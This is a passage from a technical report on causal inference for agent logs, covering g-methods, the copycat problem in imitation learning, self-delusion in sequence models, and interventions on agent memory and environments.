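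**G-estimation** starts from a guess about the effect of an action. The analyst subtracts the guessed effect from the outcomes and checks whether the remainder is still related to the action, given the history before it. The right guess leaves no relation. The method begins with the last action and works backwards:

```
Σ ( Y − ψ1 A1 ) × ( A1 − p1 )            =  0
Σ ( Y − ψ1 A1 − ψ0 A0 ) × ( A0 − p0 )    =  0
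```

Each sum includes all runs, p1 and p0 are the probabilities of each action given the history before it, and ψ1 and ψ0 are the effects. With ψ1 = 0, only the 500 runs with a crash contribute to the first sum. The 400 shutdowns add 0.2 each and the 100 others subtract 0.8 each, so the sum is zero and the shutdown has no effect. The second equation gives ψ0 = 0 in the same way.

These methods also recover effects that exist. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, constructed a group of 15,000 imaginary people and specified each person's outcome under every combination of two exposures:

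| Risk of the outcome | Neither exposure | Second only | First only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 66% | 62% | 52% | 48% |
| No adjustment | 39% | 74% | 51% | 51% |
| Ordinary adjustment | 59% | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| G-formula or weighting | 66% | 62% | 52% | 48% |

The two exposures together lower the risk by 18 percentage points. Without adjustment they seem to raise it by 12 points, and with ordinary adjustment they seem to have almost no effect.

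The methods differ once the analyst has to replace exact counts with fitted models. In the warning-light example, the self-test changes both the probability that the light is on and the crash rate among runs with the light on, and the two changes cancel in the g-formula. Standard regression models generally can't reproduce this cancellation exactly, so with enough data the g-formula will produce an effect that does not exist. Richardson and Rotnitzky call this the null paradox, and Robins designed the models behind g-estimation partly to avoid it. Rop, Maposa and colleagues nevertheless found in *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (2025) that weighting was the most common choice in recent medical research, at 64.3%.

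### What the methods assume

All three methods depend on sequential exchangeability, which means that, among runs with the same logged history, the next action is independent of how the run would turn out under a given sequence of actions. The warning-light example satisfies this condition because the agent's choice to shut down depends only on the light and chance.

The condition can hold even if the log omits some of what affects the intermediate state. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a study of rubber workers exposed to formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes. Workers with sensitive eyes could choose a job without exposure when they were hired, and they were also more likely to leave later. Nobody recorded eye sensitivity, so the effect of exposure on leaving could not be estimated from the data. But eye sensitivity affects survival only through exposure, so the g-formula still gave the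 right effect of exposure on survival.

The second assumption is positivity. Bulbulia (2024) defines it in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* as a non-zero chance of each treatment for every combination of values of the relevant variables. The assumption fails when one of those variables perfectly predicts the treatment.

The third assumption is consistency, which requires that a run in which the policy chose certain actions turns out as it would have if someone had imposed them. Vaguely defined actions violate this assumption. For example, if "shut down" covers both an orderly stop and a power cut, the effect depends on the mixture of the two in the log. A policy that stores its own commands can also violate it, because its memory after an imposed action may differ from its memory after choosing the same action itself.

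### An unlogged hint in memory

Suppose a faulty machine makes a faint noise early in the run, before logging starts, and the agent keeps this in memory. With the light on, the agent shuts the machine down with probability 0.9 if it heard the noise and 0.6 if it did not. With the light off, there is no fault and no noise, and the probability of a shutdown is 0.2, as before. The actions still have no effect on crashes.

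| Actions | Runs with a crash | Runs without | G-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test, shutdown | 225 | 150 | 60% |
| Self-test, no shutdown | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| No self-test, shutdown | 225 | 50 | 50% |
| No self-test, no shutdown | 25 | 200 | 50% |

After a self-test, shutting down now seems to triple the crash rate. The log contains 375 shutdowns in 500 such runs, which gives an estimated shutdown probability of 0.75. Weighting with this estimate gives the same wrong answers as the g-formula. G-estimation with one effect for all situations gives an estimated increase in the crash rate of 24 percentage points from a shutdown. More runs would not help, and nothing in these logged variables distinguishes this case from one in which shutdowns do cause crashes.

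Adjusting for more variables can make such an error worse. Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments*, simulated data with an unmeasured confounder. When they also adjusted for a variable that affected only the treatments, the g-formula's estimates became more biased. An example of such a variable would be a maintenance schedule that prompts shutdowns but has no other connection with crashes. Adjusting for it removes harmless variation in the shutdowns, so the hint accounts for more of the remaining variation. The simulations also showed that a variable with more than a very weak link to the unmeasured confounder is usually worth including, since it partly stands in for the confounder.

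The hint doesn't bias the estimate if the log records the probability with which the agent made each choice. For shutdowns after a self-test, the weights are 1 / (0.5 × 0.9) for runs with the noise and 1 / (0.5 × 0.6) for runs without it. The weighted counts are 225 / 0.45 = 500 and 150 / 0.3 = 500, so the crash rate is again 50%. The same calculation gives 50% for the runs without a shutdown. The analyst doesn't need to know what the agent remembered, because the recorded probability already reflects it.

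### Known probabilities, an advantage over medicine

Doctors cannot state the probability with which they would have prescribed a drug, so medical researchers have to estimate it, except in trials that assign treatment at random. These estimates can greatly affect the results. In the trial that Al Tawil and colleagues reanalysed, 65 of the 138 lung cancer patients on the control drug later switched to the experimental one. The researchers estimated how the drugs would have compared if nobody had switched, and reported cumulative hazard ratios. These divide the death rate accumulated over time on the experimental drug by that on the control drug, so a value below 1 favours the experimental drug. Under different modelling choices, weighting gave ratios between 0.38 and 0.73, and the g-formula gave ratios between 0.61 and 0.72.

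Shinozaki and Suzuki show that a small mistake in the probabilities can reverse a conclusion. When they left one interaction out of their model for the second exposure, the estimated effect of that exposure among people without the first went from a 6% reduction in risk to a 2% increase. "Doubly robust" methods reduce this danger by combining a model of the treatment with a model of the outcome, and they remain correct if either model is right.

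When a learned policy draws its actions at random, the program that makes the draw can save the exact probability of the action drawn. The saved probability must be that of the action carried out, after any rule has dropped unlikely options and any filter has blocked commands. The random draw must also be independent of everything else that affects the outcome.

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. Once an agent has written "I will shut the machine down", the shutdown command has a probability close to 1, because the agent already made the choice in its reasoning. The analyst should therefore treat the reasoning and the command as one action. To estimate its probability, the analyst can generate many continuations from the context before the reasoning began and take the share that shut the machine down.

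### Deterministic policies

Many learned policies always take the action they rate highest. Suppose such an agent shuts the machine down exactly when the light is on. The light is always on after a self-test, so the log has no runs in which the agent then keeps the machine running. Among runs without a self-test, none has a shutdown with the light off or continued running with it on. Of the four sequences, only a self-test followed by a shutdown has a crash rate that can be estimated from the log. For the others, the g-formula requires crash rates from situations that never occur, and weighting would require dividing by zero. A fitted model may still produce an estimate, but it comes from the model's assumptions about those situations.

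If a coin toss decided whether the self-test ran, the analyst can still use the log to estimate the test's total effect, including any effect it has through later actions. Robins's methods also cover rules, in which a later action depends on what has happened, and this agent always follows the rule "shut down if the light is on". The analyst can compare runs with and without the self-test while the agent responds in its usual way.

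If a deterministic policy appears to vary its actions in the same logged situation, it is responding to something the log leaves out, possibly another hint. The analyst can use this variation only if its source is known not to bias the estimate. For example, grain in a camera image might change the agent's choice. If the log contains the true state of the machine and the grain affects the outcome only through that choice, the grain randomizes the choice as a coin toss would.

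### Weights over long runs

Positivity can hold at every step and still leave very few runs that follow a long sequence of actions. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the effect of a fixed sequence of 50 actions, and the policy would choose the required action with probability 0.9 at each step. The probability that it follows the whole sequence is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Of 10,000 runs, about 52 do so, each with a weight of 194, and the rest contribute nothing to the estimate. Over 200 steps, the probability falls below one in a billion.

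Comparing one random policy with another does not avoid this. Bareinboim and colleagues use the term off-policy learning for learning from data that a different policy generated. Each step's weight is then the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the old policy takes the usual one with probability 0.9 while the new policy takes it with probability 0.8. The average squared weight per step is 0.8² / 0.9 + 0.2² / 0.1 = 1.11. Over 50 steps this grows to 194, so for estimating an average outcome, 10,000 runs are again worth only about 52.

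Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. Another option is a marginal structural model, which assumes a simple relation between the sequence of actions and the outcome, such as a fixed effect per shutdown. Runs with different sequences can then contribute to the same estimate. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because even six yes-or-no actions allow 64 sequences. Richardson and Rotnitzky warn that these models are still unstable when weights vary widely, and note that g-estimation generally does not have this problem. G-estimation requires an assumption about how each action's effect depends on the history.

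It is often better to estimate the effect of changing a single action. To estimate what would happen if the agent took the less likely action at step 20 and then carried on as usual, the analyst needs to weight only step 20. If that action has a probability of 0.1, about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are usable, each with a weight of 10. But the result is an average over all the situations that agents face at step 20, and the log may contain no other example of the exact situation in one particular run.

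### When to stop analysing the log

A few checks can show that further analysis of a log is unlikely to settle the question:

- The policy never took the alternative action in the situations of interest.
- The memory may hold unlogged information about the outcome, and nobody recorded the action probabilities.
- A handful of runs carry most of the total weight.
- Reasonable models disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative.

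In the 50-step example, an experimenter who imposed the sequence in 52 new runs would learn about as much as from the 10,000 recorded runs. Unless new runs are very expensive or dangerous, the experiment is the better choice.

In the simplest experiment, a coin toss sets each action, regardless of the state. Neither the light nor anything in the agent's memory then influences the shutdown, so the analyst can compare crash rates without adjusting for either. With 400 runs per action sequence and crash rates near 50%, the difference in crash rate between two sequences has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

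If it would be unsafe to leave a machine running half the times its warning light is on, the experimenter can let the probabilities depend on the light, for example 0.8 and 0.2 as before. Robins analysed this design as a set of smaller trials, one for the first action and one for the second action in each situation the first can lead to. The analyst again needs a g-method, but now the experimenter has chosen the probabilities it uses.

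## Checking whether a policy responds to the world or copies its own past actions

An analyst can mistake a correlation for a cause, and training can build the same mistake into a policy. The risk is greatest in imitation learning, where a network learns from recordings to predict what an expert did next. Experts usually keep doing what they were just doing, so the last action predicts the next one well. A network that receives a history as input can therefore reach a low training error by repeating the last action, regardless of what the camera shows.

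A policy that copies its own past actions can appear to respond to its present input. For example, a car that brakes while a pedestrian is crossing may be braking only because it was already braking.

### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it is on in most frames in which the driver continues to brake, so the first network can learn to brake only when the light is on. It then never starts braking when it drives on the road, and it drives worse than the network that sees only the road.

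To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they printed a number representing that action in a corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

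Wang and colleagues' earlier results on simulated driving show the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

Their remedy relies on intervention. They trained one network while randomly hiding different parts of its input, then ran it in the environment and favoured the choices of what to hide that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to identify the inputs the expert had used. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. The recordings alone could not have shown that the number should be discarded, because it helped to predict the expert's recorded actions.

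In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form of the problem, in which the misleading input is the previous action. They called it the copycat problem. Suppose a driver in a 100-step recording waits at a red light for the first 50 steps and drives for the rest. Repeating the previous action gives the right answer in 98 of 99 predictions. A policy that responds to the light but misreads it in 2% of frames scores slightly lower, even though the copying policy would never start driving again after stopping at the light.

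According to Wen and colleagues, copying is likely when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. Two camera frames are often enough to recover past actions, because they show whether the car has moved. Removing the action record from the input therefore does not prevent copying.

They exposed the problem with a simple measurement. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone, once on the expert's runs and once on the imitator's. If the imitator copies, its actions should be easier to predict. This was the case in all six simulated robot tasks, of which five appear here:

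| Prediction error | Expert | Imitator with history | Imitator after the remedy below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (× 10⁻³) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 2.26 |
| Humanoid (× 10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 1.33 |
| Reacher (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.32 | 2.99 |
| Walker2d (× 10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 3.07 |
| HalfCheetah (× 10⁻²) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 5.40 |

The imitator's error was 3 to 39 times smaller than the expert's. The more predictable an imitator was compared with the expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah agents never started moving.

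The remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy loses only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't contain. Average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where the expert scored 2,428.

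In Reacher and Walker2d, the improved policy was less predictable than the expert but still earned much less reward, so predictability at or below the expert's level does not guarantee good imitation. A copying policy can also make some good use of its history. In five of the six tasks, imitators that received two observations outperformed those that received only one, even before the remedy.

### Policies that depend on the past too little

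Many newer robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. Older regression policies output a single best guess. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the measurement on both kinds and expressed it as a ratio:

```
action predictability ratio = expert's prediction error / policy's prediction error
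```

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions follow from its earlier ones more closely than the expert's do. On three simulated manipulation tasks, regression policies had ratios above 1, as one would expect from the copycat problem. Diffusion policies had ratios roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert level.

Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as to predict future ones. These are some of the success rates, where "square" is a task of fitting a square part onto a peg and the long version requires memory of earlier steps:

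| Policy and task | No history | History | History with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, square | 79% | 17% | 89% |
| Diffusion, long square | 12% | 3% | 93% |
| Regression, square | 19% | 78% | 74% |
| Regression, long square | 0% | 89% | 90% |

History harmed the diffusion policies unless they also had to reproduce past actions. It greatly helped the regression policies, even though only they had ratios above 1. A policy with a high ratio can therefore still use memory well.

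Training a diffusion policy to predict its past 16 actions, a method called past-token prediction, helped more than adding those actions to its input. On four real-robot tasks, policies trained with past-token prediction had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but no past-token prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

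At run time, the policy can also use the method to choose between plans. It generates several candidates, each with its own reconstruction of the past, and carries out the one whose reconstruction best matches the actions already taken. This improved success by about 5% on three difficult tasks. It also lets past actions directly influence the next choice, so the causal graph should include an arrow from past actions to that choice.

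### Thin coverage of possible histories

Mark and colleagues, whose drawer search appears throughout this report, trace the problem to the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-expert demonstrations cover very few of them. If a robot fumbles a grasp twice, its history may look unlike any in the demonstrations, even though the state of the task has not changed.

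The researchers studied this in a simulated task where a robot enters the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons. After pressing a 1, the correct next digit could be 1, 2 or 3, so the policy must keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. To find out whether it did, they trained a separate classifier to predict this number from the policy's internal features.

One experiment varied the length of the action chunk, the sequence of actions that a policy predicts at once. On expert runs, the classifier could read the count from the features of policies that predicted either 10 or 50 steps. On the policies' own runs, it did 7.2 times worse than on expert runs with short chunks and 2.9 times worse with long ones. Short chunks also greatly reduced task performance, though they had little effect on a policy that received the true count as an input.

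A policy that predicted 50 steps but carried out only 10 did much better than one trained to predict 10. So the benefit comes largely from learning to predict more steps, not just from committing to longer movements. This is probably because a policy can predict the next few steps well by repeating its last movement, but a longer prediction has to include the moment when the movement changes.

The researchers then trained the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which should have been an ideal fix. Accuracy improved on new expert runs but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, where guessing among the seven possible counts would give 14%. Task success, measured as the share of buttons pressed in the right order, fell from 56% to 19%.

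Mark and colleagues infer that the main bottleneck is the training data's coverage. A network cannot learn from correctly labeled expert histories which cues remain reliable after a mistake, because experts rarely make mistakes. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy on expert runs can mislead, but weaker evidence against extra training targets in general, since it tested only one target under one training procedure.

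Their own remedy, Big Picture Policies, changes what the policy receives:

1. About once a second, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers a yes-or-no question such as whether a drawer is open.
2. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that frame as a keyframe.
3. The policy receives the current images and the keyframes, but no other part of the history.

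Runs that differ only in fumbles and pauses then give the policy similar inputs. Because the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, training hides any keyframe from the last three seconds. The results on a real robot were:

| Task | Current images only | Ordinary history | Past-token prediction | Big Picture Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
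| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Mug replacement | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle (partial credit) | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The puzzle scores conceal how few attempts succeeded completely: 2 of 18 with Big Picture Policies and 2 of 18 with past-token prediction.

Past-token prediction helped with the mugs and the puzzle, where past movements reveal how far the task has progressed. It did not help with the drawers. A robot pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so reproducing the movement does not show which happened.

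The marshmallow task also produced something close to the original copycat problem. A diffusion policy with ordinary history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration. Poor coverage could explain both this behavior and the seemingly opposite finding that diffusion policies depend too little on past actions. A policy that can't tell how far the task has progressed may repeat a familiar sequence, which would raise the predictability ratio, or act erratically, which would lower it.

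The evidence on whether more data solves the problem is mixed. In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with ordinary history worse, but with enough of them it matched Big Picture Policies. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to move to one of two goals after seeing the correct one only once. Success fell as the required history grew, and it appeared to level off as the number of demonstrations increased.

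Dashora and colleagues use vision-language models only during training, to mark the parts of past and present images that matter. An encoder learns to compress the history into a short code from which another network can reconstruct those parts. They report better results than with keyframes selected at run time. This is somewhat surprising, because the password experiment failed and their encoder also learns from labels on demonstrations. The two methods differ in several ways, including what the encoder predicts and whether it stays fixed while the policy trains, and it is unclear which difference matters.

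*Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) describes a policy that instead keeps the whole history and retrieves only the most relevant parts. Training on questions about the videos steers retrieval towards useful information. The paper reports better results than methods that shrink the memory.

There is no settled best design, but the choice affects how easy a decision is to explain. A person can look through a handful of keyframes and remove one to see what changes, while a compressed code is much harder to interpret.

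### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A sequence model that predicts both actions and observations can make a related error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls it self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

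Each box holds the prize half the time, so the model learns to open each with probability 0.5. It also learns that a prize always follows. Now the model chooses box 1 at random. If it processes this choice as it would the expert's, it calculates:

```
P( prize in box 1 | box 1 opened )  =  (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5)  =  1
```

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew its location. The model's choice is not, so the right calculation treats it as an intervention:

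```
P( prize | do(open box 1) )  =  1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5  =  0.5
```

The location of the prize is a confounder because, in the recordings, it affects both the choice of box and the result. Intervening on the choice removes the location's effect on which box is chosen.

Over many steps, this error can look like copying. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model tries machine 3. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, change by these factors:

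| Result | Action treated as evidence | Action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No payout | (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 |
| Payout | (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 18 | 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 |

If the model treats its action as evidence, even a loss doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best. After one loss, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%. In one of the paper's sample runs, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In three sample runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried several machines at first, but chose machine 1 in 14 of the 15 final rounds (five per run).

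Larger networks and more recordings do not remove this error, because the model already predicts the expert correctly and goes wrong only when it starts to act. In the traffic-light example of the copycat problem, by contrast, the light is visible, so a network that fitted every recording perfectly would have to use it.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching:

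1. The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action from that prediction.
2. The environment responds to the model's action.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done.
4. Training adjusts the model according to the probability it gave to the expert's action.

During training, the model's own actions carry no information about the hidden fact, so the model learns to rely only on the results of those actions. The method needs an expert who can respond during the model's own runs. Recordings are not enough, because once the model takes a different action from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action does not help either, because the hidden fact may be different in that recording.

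In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that retraining a model on its own actions and their results can reduce the error without an expert. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game. The correct positions of the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect success after flipping the last switches, whether or not the code was right.

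After retraining, the model made better predictions about its own actions but still lacked the experts' knowledge. A measure of the gap between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The error disappears if the expert used no information hidden from the model, or if the model's observations reveal that information. With glass boxes, for example, the prize is visible, so the choice of box adds no evidence about where it is. When observations are informative but not conclusive, the error is usually small.

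Language models can make the same kind of error. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that someone named Maxwell wrote a research paper, and the guess becomes part of its context. In human writing, a confident statement about who wrote a paper is often evidence that the writer knew, so the model may go on to treat its own guess as fact. Douglas and colleagues tested small models on artificial games, so their results do not show how common this error is in deployed agents. Many deployed agents have been trained further on their own outputs, which may reduce the error.

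### Comparing how predictable the actions are

The cheapest test for copying needs only recorded actions from the expert and the policy:

1. Collect runs of both from similar starting conditions.
2. For each set of runs, train a small network to predict the next action from the previous k actions and nothing else.
3. Measure both networks' errors on runs that they did not see in training, and calculate the predictability ratio.
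4. Repeat with several values of k, because a prediction from one past action can miss longer patterns.

A ratio well above 1 may mean that the policy is copying its past actions, but there are other possible explanations. The policy may move more smoothly than a human operator, or it may have faced easier situations. A policy that responds only to the current scene may also produce a high ratio if the scene changes slowly.

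A ratio well below 1 is also ambiguous. Suppose the expert's prediction error is 0.01, and a policy computes the expert's action perfectly but adds independent noise with variance 0.09. No network can predict this noise from earlier actions, so the policy's error is at least 0.09 and the ratio at most 0.11. The policy would appear to underuse its history even though it used it exactly as the expert did. This matters for diffusion policies, which draw their actions at random. To estimate how much of the error is noise, an analyst can run the policy many times on the same recorded input and measure how much its actions vary.

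### Changing the past while the present stays the same

The predictability ratio comes from watching, so it cannot establish what causes an action. To find out, the analyst can change the recorded past, keep the current observation, and run the policy for one step. The reverse change, a new present with the same past, completes the test. For the car at the traffic light, this gives four combinations:

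| Earlier frames | Light now | Policy that responds to the light | Policy that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car waiting | Red | Brake | Brake |
| Car waiting | Green | Drive | Brake |
| Car moving | Red | Brake | Drive |
| Car moving | Green | Drive | Drive |

The two policies act differently only in the middle rows, but almost every frame of an ordinary recording belongs to the first or last row.

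If changing the history changes the action, the past influences the policy, but that influence may be appropriate. For example, a moving car needs to brake in situations where a stationary one does not. The analyst therefore has to separate past information that should affect the action from past movements that should not. In the drawer search, the analyst could edit the history so that the arm reaches the same empty drawer by a different path, or so that it takes the same path but finds keys in the drawer. A policy that uses its memory well should respond to the keys and largely ignore the change in path.

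A policy may react to an altered history only because the history looks unnatural. A replacement taken from a real run that reached nearly the same current observation is therefore better than hand-edited images. If the policy receives both past images and a list of past actions, both must come from the same run. A recurrent network has no stored list of frames to replace, so the analyst can feed it the alternative sequence from the start or edit its hidden state directly, as the next section describes.

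If the action does not change, the tested part of the past had no effect in that situation. It may still matter in others, so the analyst should repeat the test at many moments, especially those when the expert would switch actions. The test also covers only a single step, and a small tendency to repeat an action could grow as each repetition becomes part of the history that the policy sees next.

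A similar test can detect self-delusion. In the two-box case, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which box the model opens, enters the choice as if it were the model's own, and asks for the probability of a prize before revealing the result. If the predicted probabilities average 1 but the box holds a prize only half the time, the model is treating the choice as evidence of where the prize is. With a language-model agent, the experimenter can present the same claim once as the agent's own earlier guess and once as a statement from a reliable document. If the agent relies on both equally, that would suggest it does not distinguish its guesses from observations.

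### Comparing expert histories with the policy's own

A policy can predict the actions in expert recordings well by copying past actions, so the analyst also needs to measure its accuracy on the histories it produces itself. One way is to show an expert situations from the policy's own runs and compare the expert's choices with the policy's. The expert must also see the relevant history, or they will lack information that the policy had.

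An analyst can also measure how well the policy's features reveal the state of the task, as in the password experiment. The analyst uses expert runs to train a classifier that predicts the state from the features, then tests it on new expert runs and on the policy's own runs. This requires the true state for all of these runs, which a simulator can provide but a real-world log may not.

A large drop in accuracy shows that the features do not carry over to the histories the policy encounters in use, but it does not show why. The cause could be copied actions, unfamiliar camera views or fumbled grasps that no demonstration contains. If accuracy stays high but the policy still fails, the information is present in the features, but the policy may ignore or misuse it when choosing an action, or the fault may lie in its movements.

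Overall accuracy can mislead when the policy gets stuck. If a policy spends 90% of its run before the first button press, a classifier that always answers "no buttons pressed" is right 90% of the time, even if the features contain no information about the count. The analyst should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each state of the task and compare it with guessing.

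## Intervening on the environment and on the policy's memory

Changing a recorded history and running the policy for one step shows whether the past influences an action, but not whether the policy normally stores information about the past in its memory or recovers it from traces in the environment. To find out, an experimenter has to change either the memory or the environment, leave the other unchanged, and then let the run continue.

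### Branching a simulated run

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind combined their branching simulator with a small causal model. The simulator lets an analyst change the random seed, a state, an observation or an action at any step, and any later difference from the original run results from that change.

The causal model is much smaller than the simulation. The analyst picks a few variables, such as the cue an agent saw and the side it ended up on, draws arrows between them, and estimates the probabilities from many simulated runs. Some interventions force an event that would never happen in an ordinary run, such as a tile of lava appearing next to the agent. Such runs contain no information about what follows the event, so the analyst has to simulate extra branches that start from it.

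Researchers can use the finished model to answer questions about seeing, doing and imagining, and Déletang and colleagues advise checking the answers in the simulator. Without a simulator, researchers can still use the model to answer a counterfactual question, but only with further assumptions. In one test, an unknown agent took a red reward in a room behind one of two gates, and the researchers asked whether it would also have taken red if the other gate had been open. They trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and assumed that the unknown agent was like one of them. Under the model, the probability that it would have taken red again was 0.992. This calculation requires a suitable group of known agents.

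### A push in the corridor

The memory experiment used a T-shaped maze with a cue at the start of a wide corridor. A grass tile meant the reward was at the left end of the T, and a sand tile meant it was at the right end. The agents could see only one tile in each direction, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to turn. One agent had a recurrent memory layer and the other had no internal memory.

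In undisturbed runs, both agents usually reached the correct end. Each also walked along the side of the corridor nearer the reward in at least 98% of these runs, so an agent's position carried the same information as the cue. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. They simulated 1,000 runs with the push and 1,000 without it.

| Correct end reached | Agent with memory layer | Agent without |
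|---|---|---|
| Grass cue, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand cue, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass cue, pushed to the right | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand cue, pushed to the left | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The agent without a memory layer used its position as its memory. When it was pushed to the wall associated with the other cue, it usually acted as if it had seen that cue.

The recurrent agent returned to the correct side, so it must have carried some information internally, but the push does not show what it was. The agent might have stored the cue, a decision to turn left, or the fact that it had been walking along the left wall. An experimenter could rule out the last by keeping the agent at the opposite wall from the moment the cue goes out of sight. The other two are harder to separate, because in this maze the cue determines the correct turn.

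This kind of test also depends on finding every trace the policy can use. If a policy leaves two traces and the experimenter removes only one, the policy may succeed by using the other, and its success would look like evidence of internal memory. Running the same test on an agent without memory is a useful control. If that agent still succeeds, a usable trace remains.

### Which of two agents leads

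In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a blue agent and a red agent in a corridor stepped left or right at the same time. One agent, the leader, chose a direction at random. The other copied it within the same step, except that 10% of the time it picked an action at random. Observation could not identify the leader, since the probability that the blue agent led stayed at 0.5 whether the agents moved together or apart.

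The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. The probability that blue was the leader fell to 0.361 if blue also stepped left and rose to 0.823 if it stepped right. These values follow roughly from how often blue goes left, which is about nine times in ten if red leads but only half the time if blue leads, because the forced step then has no effect on it.

```
P( blue leads | do(red left), blue left )   =  0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9)  =  0.36
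P( blue leads | do(red left), blue right )  =  0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)  =  0.83
```

The published figures differ slightly because the researchers estimated the copying rate from simulated runs. A single forced step is weak evidence, especially when the agents move together. If blue matched five forced steps in a row, the probability that it was the leader would fall to about 5%.

The same approach works when the policy's memory and the environment closely track each other. The experimenter sets one and checks whether the other changes to match.

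### A plan in memory

Researchers can also edit a policy's memory directly. Several studies have done this with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are recurrent networks whose three layers each run three times per move. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The networks have no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

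Unlike the maze agents, a Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step. It doesn't need to remember a cue, but it could use its memory to hold a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plan in the agent's memory using probes, simple classifiers like the one that read the button count in the password task. One set predicted whether the agent would later step onto a square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Both sets were far more accurate than probes that received only the board.

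Accurate probes don't prove that the plan causes the agent's moves. The board is a confounder because it influences both the memory and the moves, so the memory could contain an accurate forecast of the next moves without affecting them.

Bush and colleagues therefore left the board alone and edited the memory. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. Adding these weights to the numbers stored for a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer:

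```
edited memory at the square  =  memory at the square + probe weights for the chosen answer
```

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Their edits to the agent's memory marked the short route as squares the agent would never use and marked a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with weights from untrained probes.

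| Success rate of edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
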